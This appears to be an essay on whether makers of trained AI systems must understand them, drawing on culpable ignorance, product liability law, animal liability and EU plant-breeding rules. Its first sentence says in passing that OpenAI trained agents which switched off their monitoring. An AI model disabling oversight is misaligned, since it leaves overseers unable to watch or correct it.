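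## Does making a system oblige its makers to understand it?

OpenAI trained the agents that switched off its monitoring, ran them for its own benefit and had better access to them than anyone else. Many people feel that a company in that position has no business being ignorant of how its product works. The argument behind the feeling goes roughly like this:

1. A company that releases a trained network chooses to create a risk for other people.
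2. The company profits from the network, while much of the risk falls on people who gain little from it.
3. The company can investigate the risk better than anyone else, because it has the weights, the training records and the staff.
4. It could have waited, or decided not to release the network at all.
5. People who put others at risk for their own gain ought to find out what they can about the risk. If they could have cured their ignorance, it doesn't excuse them.
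6. So makers who don't know how their network works have less of an excuse than an airline that doesn't know how its pilots' brains work.

An airline that hires a pilot also chooses to create a risk and profits from it. The main difference, in the third step, is that the airline could learn very little more about the pilot's brain by trying.

The fifth step is hard to reject, but it only requires the company to find out about the risk. To show that the company must understand the network, one also has to show that nobody can judge the risk well enough without understanding the network. That is true of only some networks and uses.

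The philosopher Holly Smith examined this kind of blame in a 1983 article, "Culpable Ignorance". She imagined a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He is unaware of the danger only because he hasn't read the latest issue of his medical journal. When he turns on the oxygen, he is doing what he thinks best, so if we blame him, it is for his earlier failure to read the journal.

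In the 1940s and early 1950s, hospitals gave premature babies plenty of oxygen, and about 10,000 went blind before an American trial confirmed the cause in 1954. The trial compared babies given a lot of oxygen with babies given less, so doctors learned of the danger without learning how oxygen damages the eye. Few people blame a doctor who gave too much oxygen in 1945, when the journals had published no warning, but a doctor who did the same in 1960 had no such excuse.

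An AI company that skips a well-known safety test is like the doctor in 1960. A company whose model fails in a way nobody had imagined is more like the doctor in 1945, except that the doctor could reasonably leave the research to others. If a company keeps its model secret, nobody else can do the research.

### The shipowner's evidence

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old, poorly built ship that had often needed repairs. The owner considered paying for an overhaul but talked himself out of his doubts, partly by reflecting that the ship had already survived many voyages and storms. It sank with everyone aboard, and he collected the insurance money. Clifford held him guilty of their deaths, however sincerely he believed the ship was safe, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence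 he had. Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

Clifford criticized the owner for not investigating, which he could have done without becoming an expert on ships. He could have hired a shipwright to look for rotten planks and loose fastenings. The shipwright would have needed to know which planks hold a ship together and what rot does to them, but not a theory of how a hull behaves in a storm. The owner's duty was therefore to have good evidence that the ship was sound. Inspecting the inside of a ship is an easy way to get such evidence, because shipwrights know what each part is for. Nobody can yet inspect a large neural network as reliably.

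The owner did have some behavioural evidence from the ship's past voyages, but trusting it was a mistake. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case made the same mistake with the aircraft's long record. A ship's record becomes less relevant as its timbers rot. A network's record becomes less relevant when people put it to new uses, even though its weights don't change.

Parliament was dealing with real shipowners like this at the time. After Samuel Plimsoll campaigned against overloaded "coffin ships", an 1876 law required owners to mark on the hull how deeply a ship could safely be loaded, but owners could choose where to put the mark until 1890. A properly placed line makes a ship safer whether or not its owner understands why.

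### Can anyone have a duty to do the impossible?

Most philosophers accept that people can't have a duty to do something they are unable to do. Nobody can yet explain how a large language model works as a whole, so it seems nobody can have a duty to explain one.

Even if makers can't understand a system, they can refrain from releasing it. A man who can't swim has no duty to dive in after a drowning child, but he does have a duty not to take a job as a lifeguard. Any company could likewise obey the rule "understand the model or don't release it", but that doesn't make the rule a good one. Lifeguards have to be able to swim to do their job safely, but they don't need to know how muscles contract. Supporters of the rule have to show that understanding a model is more like being able to swim than like knowing how muscles contract.

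Some companies answer that if they held back, others would build the same thing less carefully. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei compares AI progress to a bus that people can't stop but can steer. If he is right, a careful company may do more good by taking part than by abstaining. But that doesn't reduce what the company owes to people its own product harms, even if a competitor's product would have harmed them too.

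Amodei also writes that very powerful AI will be so important and autonomous that he considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how it works. This is a modest demand, since researchers who can trace how a model gets from Dallas to Austin are no longer totally ignorant. He doesn't want the law to require companies to examine the insides of their models yet, because it isn't clear what such a law should make them do. He would rather require them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability.

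In 2025 he thought powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years. On those estimates, the AI would probably come first. He suggested that if export controls on chips gave democracies a one- or two-year lead over China, they could use part of it to work on interpretability before going further. Without such a lead, he thought competition would make any slowdown essentially impossible. He therefore treats understanding as an urgent goal, but not as a condition for releasing a model.

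Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much stricter. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people could understand intelligence in principle, but that AI today is more like alchemy than chemistry. The book calls for an international halt to the race towards superintelligence, AI that is better than people at almost every mental task. They expect that a failure would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. Accepting their argument about superintelligence doesn't commit anyone to thinking that a company has to understand a network that sorts parcels.

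### Elephants and children

In 1957 an English court heard a claim against a circus whose elephant, Bullu, had chased a barking dog and knocked over a booth with people inside. The judge accepted that Bullu was about as tame as a cow but ordered the circus to pay because elephants as a species are dangerous. The Animals Act 1971 kept this rule, so the keeper of a dangerous species normally has to pay for the damage it does, however careful he was. The owner of a dog or horse is usually liable without fault only if he knew about the characteristic that made the animal dangerous.

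Ignorance can legally excuse the owner of a familiar animal but not the keeper of a dangerous one. Neither has to explain how the animal's brain works. Anyone who wants to keep a tiger at home in England needs a licence, and the local council checks things like the cage and the insurance.

Parents come closer than zookeepers to having made the creature they are responsible for, yet English law is less strict with them. They have to pay for harm their child does only if they were careless themselves, for example in supervising the child. In Germany, parents have to pay unless they prove that they supervised the child properly or that the harm would have happened anyway. In France, since a 1997 judgment, parents have generally had to pay for harm done by a child who lives with them even if they did nothing wrong. None of these countries requires parents to understand their children.

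There are good reasons to treat AI companies more strictly than English parents. Parents don't usually have children for profit. Children also gradually become answerable for their own conduct, but a trained network doesn't, so responsibility stays with the people who make and use it. Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument that control brings responsibility also applies more strongly to a company that can retrain its network than to a parent.

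### Europe's new rules for software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, requires a manufacturer to compensate people injured by its defective product, even if it wasn't careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Products include software, except free and open-source software supplied outside a business, so a hobbyist who gives away a small network isn't covered.

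Under the preamble, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, a company that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should still pay if that behaviour injures someone. This wording nearly describes a trained network.

Suppose a company sells an app that uses a trained network to suggest insulin doses. A woman takes the suggested dose, collapses and breaks her hip. Normally she would have to prove that she was injured, that the app was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. The injury is easy to prove, but the other two are hard, because she may have eaten less than she told the app, and she can't tell from the network's weights why it chose that dose.

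Under the European Union's rules, if her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, in a form she can understand. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the app is defective. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or that it obviously malfunctioned.

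If she still can't prove her case because the technology is too complex, she only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her fall. She might do this with records of other patients who collapsed after similar suggestions. The court must then presume what she couldn't prove, and the company has to rebut it. According to the Council of the European Union's text, she doesn't have to explain the app's characteristics to show that proving her case is excessively difficult. The same passage gives the aim as "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof", so the burden moves only after she has shown that a defect or a causal link is likely.

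The company doesn't have to explain the network either, but it is worse off if it can't. An engineer who could show how the network calculated the dose might prove that the woman had entered the wrong meal. Without an explanation, the company has to rely on its tests and on reruns of the app with her data. The directive therefore doesn't forbid companies to sell products they don't understand, but companies that do so risk paying damages they could otherwise have avoided.

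A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Under the Council of the European Union's text, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the manufacturer itself knew. An AI company that argued that nobody can interpret its network would still have to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, and people often discover defects by testing. If the app gives dangerous doses to patients who take a common heart drug, a trial that included such patients could have revealed the problem without explaining it.

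The defence is more likely to cover a fault that appears only in circumstances nobody could have foreseen. Courts may still be strict, as an English judgment of 2001 under the older European rules suggests. Patients had caught hepatitis C from donated blood at a time when no test could identify the infected bags. The judge rejected the defence because doctors already knew that some bags were infected. AI companies know that networks can have hidden faults, although this knowledge is much vaguer than knowing that some blood carries hepatitis. The period during which the manufacturer controls the product also counts, so as interpretability improves, the defence may become harder to use for a company that keeps updating its app.

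Countries can exclude the defence in some circumstances. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an alert from the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it and that Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products.

The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026 (the original text said 9 December, but a correction in May changed it). Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Every member state has to pass its own law by 9 December, and many are late. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament as of 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). A directive doesn't by itself let one private party sue another, so people in a country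 that misses the deadline may have to wait for the full benefit.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. It doesn't help someone wrongly refused a loan by an opaque network. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that in October Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new ones. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in its AI Act.

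Making companies pay for the harm their products cause gives them a reason to study those products, as long as the study costs less than the claims it prevents. This approach works badly for disasters too large for the company to pay for, which are the kind that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

### Would a good justification be enough?

The bioethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that in medicine, an AI system's accuracy should matter more than whether anyone can explain it. Doctors already prescribe drugs without a known mechanism, and they have often trusted mechanisms that turned out to be wrong. London wanted researchers to test each system carefully, and doctors to use it only for the tasks it had been tested on.

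A treatment with a plausible mechanism can still kill patients, and doctors may not find out without a trial. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s gave them drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The drugs did suppress the beats, but when researchers compared two of them with a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

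Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, propose justification as a different substitute for explanation. They distinguish the reasons that moved someone to make a decision from the reasons that make the decision right. They think a justification needs only the second kind, and conclude that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. Suppose a network recommends against an operation. A good justification might be that the patient is frail, the operation is risky, and she would rather have a few comfortable months at home. She and her doctor can check all of this, whether or not the network took it into account.

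An accurate explanation of how a system works can also miss what is wrong with it. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, ranking them by the predicted cost of their care. Because less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm underestimated how much help Black patients needed. A perfect account of how it predicted costs wouldn't have revealed this error, because finding it meant asking whether cost was the right thing to predict.

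The trouble with justifications is that a language model can write a persuasive one for almost anything. Suppose a network is right 95% of the time, and a second model writes a convincing argument for every correct recommendation and for 60% of the wrong ones. When a doctor finds the argument convincing, the chance that the recommendation is wrong is

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6) ≈ 3.1%

That improves on 5%, but if the second model could also argue convincingly for every wrong recommendation, the doctor would gain nothing. A justification also covers only one decision, so it can't rule out a rare danger.

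The philosopher Stefan Buijsman defends requiring AI to be explainable in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026). His earlier review, *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, discusses four papers that argue that opaque algorithms need not be explained, and finds that responsible AI may still require explanations.

A 1990s project that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 is probably the best evidence for his side. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. A neural network did best. Given one patient who had died and one who had survived, it rated the patient who died as the greater risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. But a simpler system, which learned readable rules from the same records, had learned that asthma *lowers*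 the risk of death. This was true in the records, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. Patients with asthma could have died if a hospital had used the rule to send them home.

The researchers didn't know whether the neural network had learned the same thing, so they decided not to use it on patients. More testing on the hospitals' records wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the pattern held in all of them. A randomised trial might have exposed it, but only by putting patients at risk. London could reply that predicting deaths under existing care is a different task from deciding whom to send home, and that nobody had tested the network on the second. That's fair, but the researchers noticed the difference because they had a model they could read.

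Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that when a system decides what people may see or which benefits they receive, they need reasons they can follow, or even its correct decisions will seem arbitrary. He cites the philosopher Seth Lazar's view that the people who design and use such systems owe the public enough reasons to judge whether it is being governed legitimately. But Abiri doesn't think anyone has to dissect every output. Where explaining each decision isn't feasible, a company could publish the principles its system is meant to follow, send a short letter in plain language about each serious decision, and offer a way to appeal. A well-run benefits office already does much the same without explaining how its clerks' brains work.

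### The cost of waiting

In "The Will to Believe" (1896), William James replied that Clifford was so afraid of being wrong that he forgot what people lose by not acting, like a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. Companies and regulators that hold back a useful system until someone can explain it also lose its benefits in the meantime. Amodei points out that opacity already keeps AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses, and is a legal obstacle in mortgage assessments, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions.

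Suppose a diagnostic network would save *S* lives a year, and explaining it would take *T* years. There is a probability *p* that it has a hidden fault that would kill *D* people before anyone stopped it, and a probability *q* that the explanation would reveal the fault. Waiting saves lives on average only if

*p* × *q* × *D* > *S* × *T*

If the network would save 100 lives a year, waiting two years for an explanation would lose 200 lives. If the chance of a fault is 5% and the explanation would reveal it half the time, waiting is worthwhile only if *D*, the number of people the fault would kill, is more than 8,000. A hospital that keeps track of its patients ought to notice a fault long before that many die, so it shouldn't wait. But if a fault could kill a million people, waiting would be worthwhile even if the chance of a fault were only one in a thousand, because it would save an average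 of 500 lives (0.001 × 0.5 × 1,000,000).

The calculation leaves out who bears the risk. Clifford's emigrants might have accepted some danger for a new life, but the owner never told them about the state of the ship. A patient who chooses to use a network knowing that nobody can explain it has less reason to complain than a pedestrian hit by a driverless car.

After the oxygen trial, doctors gave premature babies much less oxygen out of caution. Fewer babies went blind, but more died. In 1973 the physiologist Kenneth Cross estimated that about 16 babies had died for each one whose sight was saved. Doctors later learned to measure the oxygen in each baby's blood and adjust the supply, long before anyone had worked out how oxygen damages the eye.

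## Is it the origin that matters, or what usually comes with it?

A trained network has makers and a brain doesn't, but they also differ in other ways. A company can run thousands of identical copies of a network, repair them all at once by retraining, and replace them within months. The network has a short track record and makes mistakes that nobody expects, such as classifying an apple as a phone. It also has no right to object when someone looks inside it. Any of these six features might be the real reason for a stricter explanatory standard. We can try to find out which ones matter by imagining cases that combine them differently.

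### Three unusual pilots

Suppose an aviation regulator is considering three candidates. The first belongs to a newly discovered species that is as clever as humans and shares an ancestor with us. The second is a trained network that has flown airliners for a century without anyone changing it. The third is a copy of an experienced pilot's brain, running as software.

| | Human pilot | New network | New species | Century-old network | Copied pilot |
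|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people make it? | no | yes | no | yes | partly |
| Does it have identical copies? | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Is it easy to repair? | no | fairly | no | fairly | perhaps |
| Does it change quickly? | no | yes | no | no | only if someone edits it |
| Does it have a long record? | yes | no | no | yes | partly |
| Does it fail in familiar ways? | yes | no | no | yes | mostly |
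| Can it refuse inspection? | yes | no | yes | no | perhaps |

An airline would be reckless to hire a member of the new species as a pilot after the usual 1,500 flight hours. That much experience is enough for a human because earlier pilots with similar training have flown safely for years, but nobody would know whether the newcomers fall asleep without warning or panic in thin air. A regulator should want years of flights beside a human captain, and probably some research into how the newcomers' brains cope with stress and lack of oxygen. That is more than it requires of human pilots, and the newcomers' origin can't be the reason, because they evolved too.

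The century-old network could reasonably face a milder test than a new one. If 10,000 aircraft had each used it for 3,000 hours a year, it would have flown three billion hours. If it had never failed catastrophically, that record would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that it does so less than once in a billion hours. Explaining its neurons would add little safety, as long as it kept flying similar aircraft in similar conditions.

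A long record is less reassuring when conditions change. Many programs from the 1960s and 1970s stored only the last two digits of the year. They worked for decades, but many would have failed in January 2000 if programmers hadn't corrected them. The programmers could do this because they could read the code and see what would happen to the dates. An airline that wanted to use the old network on a new kind of aircraft would likewise need new tests, or an explanation that covered the new conditions.

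Nobody can yet copy a brain into software, not even a worm's. If engineers ever copy a pilot's brain, they will have to show that they copied it accurately. The pilot's record would then be good evidence of how the copy flies. But if an airline ran 10,000 copies, a weakness that used to endanger one aircraft at a time could endanger 10,000 at once. The copies should therefore meet a stricter test than the pilot did, even though evolution, growth and learning produced the mechanism in both.

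### One flaw and a million decisions

Suppose a lender has a million loan applications to decide, and any decision maker, human or machine, has a 1% chance of a flaw that makes all its decisions bad. If one model decides every application, there is a 1% chance that the flaw causes a million bad decisions and a 99% chance that it causes none. If a million people each decide one application, and their flaws are independent, the flaw will cause about 10,000 bad decisions.

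The average is 10,000 either way, but the spread is very different. For *n* people who each have a probability *p* of the flaw, the standard deviation is

√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)) = √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 100

so the number of bad decisions will almost certainly be between 9,700 and 10,300. For the single model it is

*n* × √(*p* × (1 − *p*)) ≈ 99,500

or about a thousand times as large.

A lender can plan for 10,000 bad decisions by hiring staff to hear appeals and setting money aside for compensation. A million at once might bankrupt it, and then nobody would be compensated. This is a reason to prefer the people even if the average number of bad decisions is the same, and it is a stronger reason if a society can't recover from the harm.

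The calculation flatters people, however, because their flaws are not independent. They share teachers, textbooks and prejudices. If the correlation between any two people's flaws is ρ, the standard deviation becomes

√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ))

A correlation of only 0.01 raises it from 100 to about 10,000. The doctors who gave premature babies too much oxygen in the 1940s had learned the same practice, so their mistakes weren't independent.

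Crops can also share a flaw that nobody engineered. By 1970, breeders had spread the same genes, carried outside the cell nucleus, to more than 80% of the maize in the United States. Plants with these genes produced no pollen, which saved seed companies the work of removing the tassels by hand. The genes also made the plants vulnerable to a new strain of a fungus, which destroyed about 15% of the national crop that year.

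If testers miss a flaw in one of many identical copies of a system, all the others have it too. This complicates Hill's view that human opacity is acceptable partly because it is uniform.

### When is it worth looking inside?

Looking for a flaw is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that there is a flaw, *r* the chance that an inspection would find it and someone could fix it, *L* the loss it would otherwise cause, and *c* the cost of the inspection, including any delay.

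Suppose each bad loan decision costs £100. A flaw in the lender's model would cost £100 million over a million decisions. If the chance of a flaw is 1%, and inspectors have an even chance of finding and fixing it, an inspection is worth up to

0.01 × 0.5 × £100,000,000 = £500,000

A loan officer might decide 10,000 applications in her career, so the same flaw in her would cost £1 million. Suppose bad habits are harder to find and correct in people, and *r* is only 0.1. Inspecting her is then worth up to

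0.01 × 0.1 × £1,000,000 = £1,000

The lender should be willing to spend 500 times as much on inspecting the model as on inspecting one officer. Copying accounts for a factor of 100, because one inspection of the model covers as many decisions as 100 officers would make. Ease of repair accounts for the remaining factor of five.

A short track record and unfamiliar ways of failing also favour inspection, because they make it harder to rule out a serious flaw. Rapid change has a mixed effect, because it gives outsiders less time to learn about each version but also reduces the value of inspecting it. If the lender replaces its model ten times during the million decisions, each version decides only 100,000 applications, and inspecting it is worth £50,000. A regulator could sensibly ask a company that changes its model this often to keep each version longer.

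Good monitoring also reduces the value of an inspection. If complaints would reveal the flaw after 1,000 decisions, the loss is only £100,000 and inspecting beforehand is worth £500. The formula applies to any inspection, including ordinary tests, so to justify the further cost of a mechanistic explanation, *r* should count only the flaws that cheaper methods would miss.

The lender's own calculation may give a different result, because the lender pays for the inspection while its customers bear much of the loss. That is a reason for a regulator to get involved. But the decision maker's origin isn't one of the four quantities in the formula, so it matters here only if it changes one of them.

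### The right to refuse inspection

Inspecting a pilot could harm her interests. A brain scan might reveal an illness she wants to keep private, and an employer could misuse the result. Laws passed in 1988 and 2008 stop most private employers in the United States from screening applicants with lie detectors or asking for their genetic information. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and information taken from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered a company to delete brain data collected from a former senator through a headset he had bought.

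People can refuse to be examined, but refusing can disqualify them from a job. A pilot who declines a medical examination can't fly passengers. If a brain scan could reliably predict dangerous flying, a regulator might reasonably require it for a licence. So pilots face so little inspection partly because no such scan exists, not only because of privacy.

Medical privacy can still lead to deaths. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Two weeks earlier a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for him, but nobody told the airline or the aviation authorities. France's accident investigators later recommended clearer rules on when doctors should break confidentiality. They also recognised that pilots hide illnesses because they fear losing their licences and income. If every visit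 to a psychiatrist could end a career, more pilots would avoid psychiatrists, and examiners might learn less about pilots' health.

Few people think today's networks have a comparable interest in privacy. A network's weights can contain trade secrets or personal details from its training data, but these belong to people and companies, and inspectors can promise to keep them confidential. A network's lack of a right to refuse inspection removes an objection that would apply to a person, but it isn't itself a reason to inspect the network.

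The copied pilot is a harder case. It might be the easiest pilot to inspect, because engineers could read every number in the software, but those numbers would include the original pilot's memories, and she could object to a stranger reading them. If the copy had experiences of its own, which philosophers dispute, it would presumably have the same right to refuse as she does.

### How much should a plant breeder have to explain?

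European crop law is a practical example of rules that depend on a plant's origin. A 2001 directive requires a risk assessment and an authorisation before anyone can release or sell a genetically modified organism, and labelling and monitoring afterwards. Applicants normally have to describe the change in molecular detail, including what DNA they added, where it ended up and which proteins it produces. A breeder who crosses two kinds of wheat has to show that the new variety is distinct, uniform and stable, and that it grows well enough to be worth planting, but she doesn't have to identify any of its genes.

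Conventional breeding resembles training a neural network. The breeder chooses a procedure and a goal, such as a higher yield, and keeps the plants that do best, often without knowing which genes have changed. She may start by damaging the DNA at random. Golden Promise, a barley long popular with whisky distillers, came from seeds that breeders had exposed to gamma rays. Someone who edits a gene chooses which part of the DNA to change, which is closer to design. So the law requires the most explanation from the people who already know the most about what they changed, which would be backwards if its aim were to reduce opacity.

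The official reasons concern other features. Mutagenesis changes a plant's own DNA without adding any from another species. A French farmers' union and eight other associations challenged a French law that exempted plants produced this way from the GMO rules. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018), these plants are GMOs if the technique changes their DNA in a way that doesn't occur naturally. The EU's GMO directive exempts techniques with a long safety record, such as radiation, but the court refused to extend this exemption to newer ones, including gene editing. It reasoned that the newer techniques could have the same effects as adding a foreign gene, so their risks might be similar, and that they produce new varieties "at a rate out of all proportion" to the older methods.

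Origin thus decided whether the directive covered a plant, but the court justified the stricter treatment by the short safety record and the speed of change. Both are sensible reasons for caution. The exemption is harder to defend because it credits each new variety with the technique's safety record, even though barley that breeders irradiated last year has none of its own.

The ruling also had an odd result for Stefan Jansson, a Swedish plant scientist who had been growing gene-edited cabbage. He photographed a plant before and after the judgment and told *Nature*, "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO" (quoted on the legal blog EU Law Analysis, 2018).

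*Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a report from the US government's main scientific advisers, the National Academies, had already argued against rules of this kind. It compares two ways of making a crop resist a weedkiller. One is to use a gene-editing tool to change a couple of the building blocks of a protein. The other is to treat thousands of plants with chemicals or radiation, then read their DNA to find the few with that change and no others. The resulting plants would appear to have similar risks and benefits, but regulators class the first as genetically engineered and the second as conventionally bred.

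The committee concluded that regulators should judge a plant variety by its characteristics rather than by how developers made it. Whether a variety needs approval should depend on how likely its new characteristics are to cause harm, how uncertain the severity of that harm is, and how many people or ecosystems it could affect. Canada already regulates crops by their novelty and potential for harm. The United States does so in theory, but two of its agencies base their decisions partly on how developers made the plant.

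Conventional breeding can produce a harmful plant. In the 1960s American breeders released the Lenape potato, which made good crisps, and withdrew it in 1970 because it contained too much of a natural poison. The National Academies found no substantiated evidence that engineered crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventionally bred ones, although they acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect. Only two engineered traits, resistance to weedkillers and to insects, were in wide use, so this record provided little evidence about other traits.

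Judging a product by its traits rather than its origin works only if someone can assess those traits. The committee hoped regulators could soon compare a new variety's genes, proteins and other molecules with those of familiar plants, and skip further tests if they found no worrying differences. Nobody has a comparable list of what a safe language model should contain. Until somebody does, how developers trained a model remains useful evidence of whether it is safe.

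### Europe's new rules for edited plants

In June 2026 the EU replaced part of the system the court had interpreted. The change only partly fits EUbusiness's description of it as a shift towards regulating plants by their final genetics rather than by how people made them.

The European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants whose developers changed their DNA at chosen places or added DNA that breeders could have introduced by crossing. It puts plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding in category 1, and the GMO rules will no longer apply to them. The rest are in category 2 and will still need a risk assessment and authorisation.

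For a plant to qualify for category 1, developers may insert or replace up to 20 DNA letters, or delete any number, at each place they edit directly. They may make no more than three such edits in each protein-coding stretch of DNA. The total must not exceed 20 changes for each copy of the plant's basic set of chromosomes, so species with more copies have a higher limit.

With these limits, the EU in effect tests whether breeding could have produced a plant instead of how people actually made it. That doesn't establish whether the plant is safe. The National Academies had said that the size of a genetic change has relatively little relevance to its risk. A one-letter change can destroy an important protein, while a much longer one may do nothing. Critics of genetic engineering also object to the limits, but because they consider them too loose. Testbiotech's *Carte blanche for a disruptive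 technology?* (2026) calls the limit of 20 changes arbitrary and warns that over 90% of these plants could reach the market without a mandatory environmental risk assessment.

Origin itself still matters. An edited plant designed to tolerate a weedkiller can't be in category 1, because such crops can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge that this can happen "regardless of the breeding technique", yet a conventionally bred plant with the same tolerance doesn't need the authorisation that the edited one does. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) adds that even for category 1, developers must provide scientific evidence linking each genetic change to the intended trait. A breeder who found the same change by chance wouldn't have to. This is a modest demand for explanation,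 and fairly easy to meet, since the developer chose the change for a reason.

For category 2, developers must always supply molecular details. The law bases any further requirements directly on the trait, the scale of planting and people's experience of growing and eating similar plants.

According to the European Commission, the regulation took effect on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and until then edited plants remain under the old GMO rules. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that on 23 September the EU courts published two lawsuits against the regulation, one from the Slovak government and one from a group that includes German organic breeders. SAFE (2026), a consumer group that supports Slovakia, says the government relies on the 2018 ruling that such plants are GMOs. That ruling interpreted the 2001 directive, which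 lawmakers can change. But the court also relied on the precautionary principle, which may give Slovakia a better argument because it is in the EU's treaties.

### What is left for origin?

If a regulator knew how many copies of a system existed, how it had performed, how it failed and how easily it could be repaired, learning who or what made it would hardly change her estimate of the risk. But she rarely knows all that, and she can infer some of it from the system's origin. A trained network, for example, probably has many copies and may fail in unfamiliar ways. Origin is also easier to establish than most of these features, since a company knows whether it trained a network, just as a developer knows whether she edited a plant. It is therefore reasonable to examine a system more closely because of its origin, provided that a good record of its own can qualify it for a lighter test.

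Origin can be hard to prove without the maker's help. If an edited plant and a bred one have identical DNA, no laboratory can tell them apart, so inspectors have to rely on the developer's records. The same would be true of two networks with identical weights, one trained and the other written by hand.

An engineered system also has a maker who can be questioned and who may owe an answer. A network's makers could have kept a record of its training and chosen a design that was easier to explain, while the new species has no maker who could have done either. This affects who must provide the evidence and what they can provide, but not how much evidence is needed to show that an aircraft is safe.

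Some people also care about origin for its own sake. The EU considers the risks of category 1 plants comparable to those of bred plants, but it forbids organic farmers to use them because it hasn't settled whether they fit the principles of organic farming. Shoppers who want to avoid edited food have a similar concern, which a label would address without explaining how the plant works. A defendant might likewise want a human judge even if a machine were equally accurate and equally well understood, and explaining the machine better would not change that.
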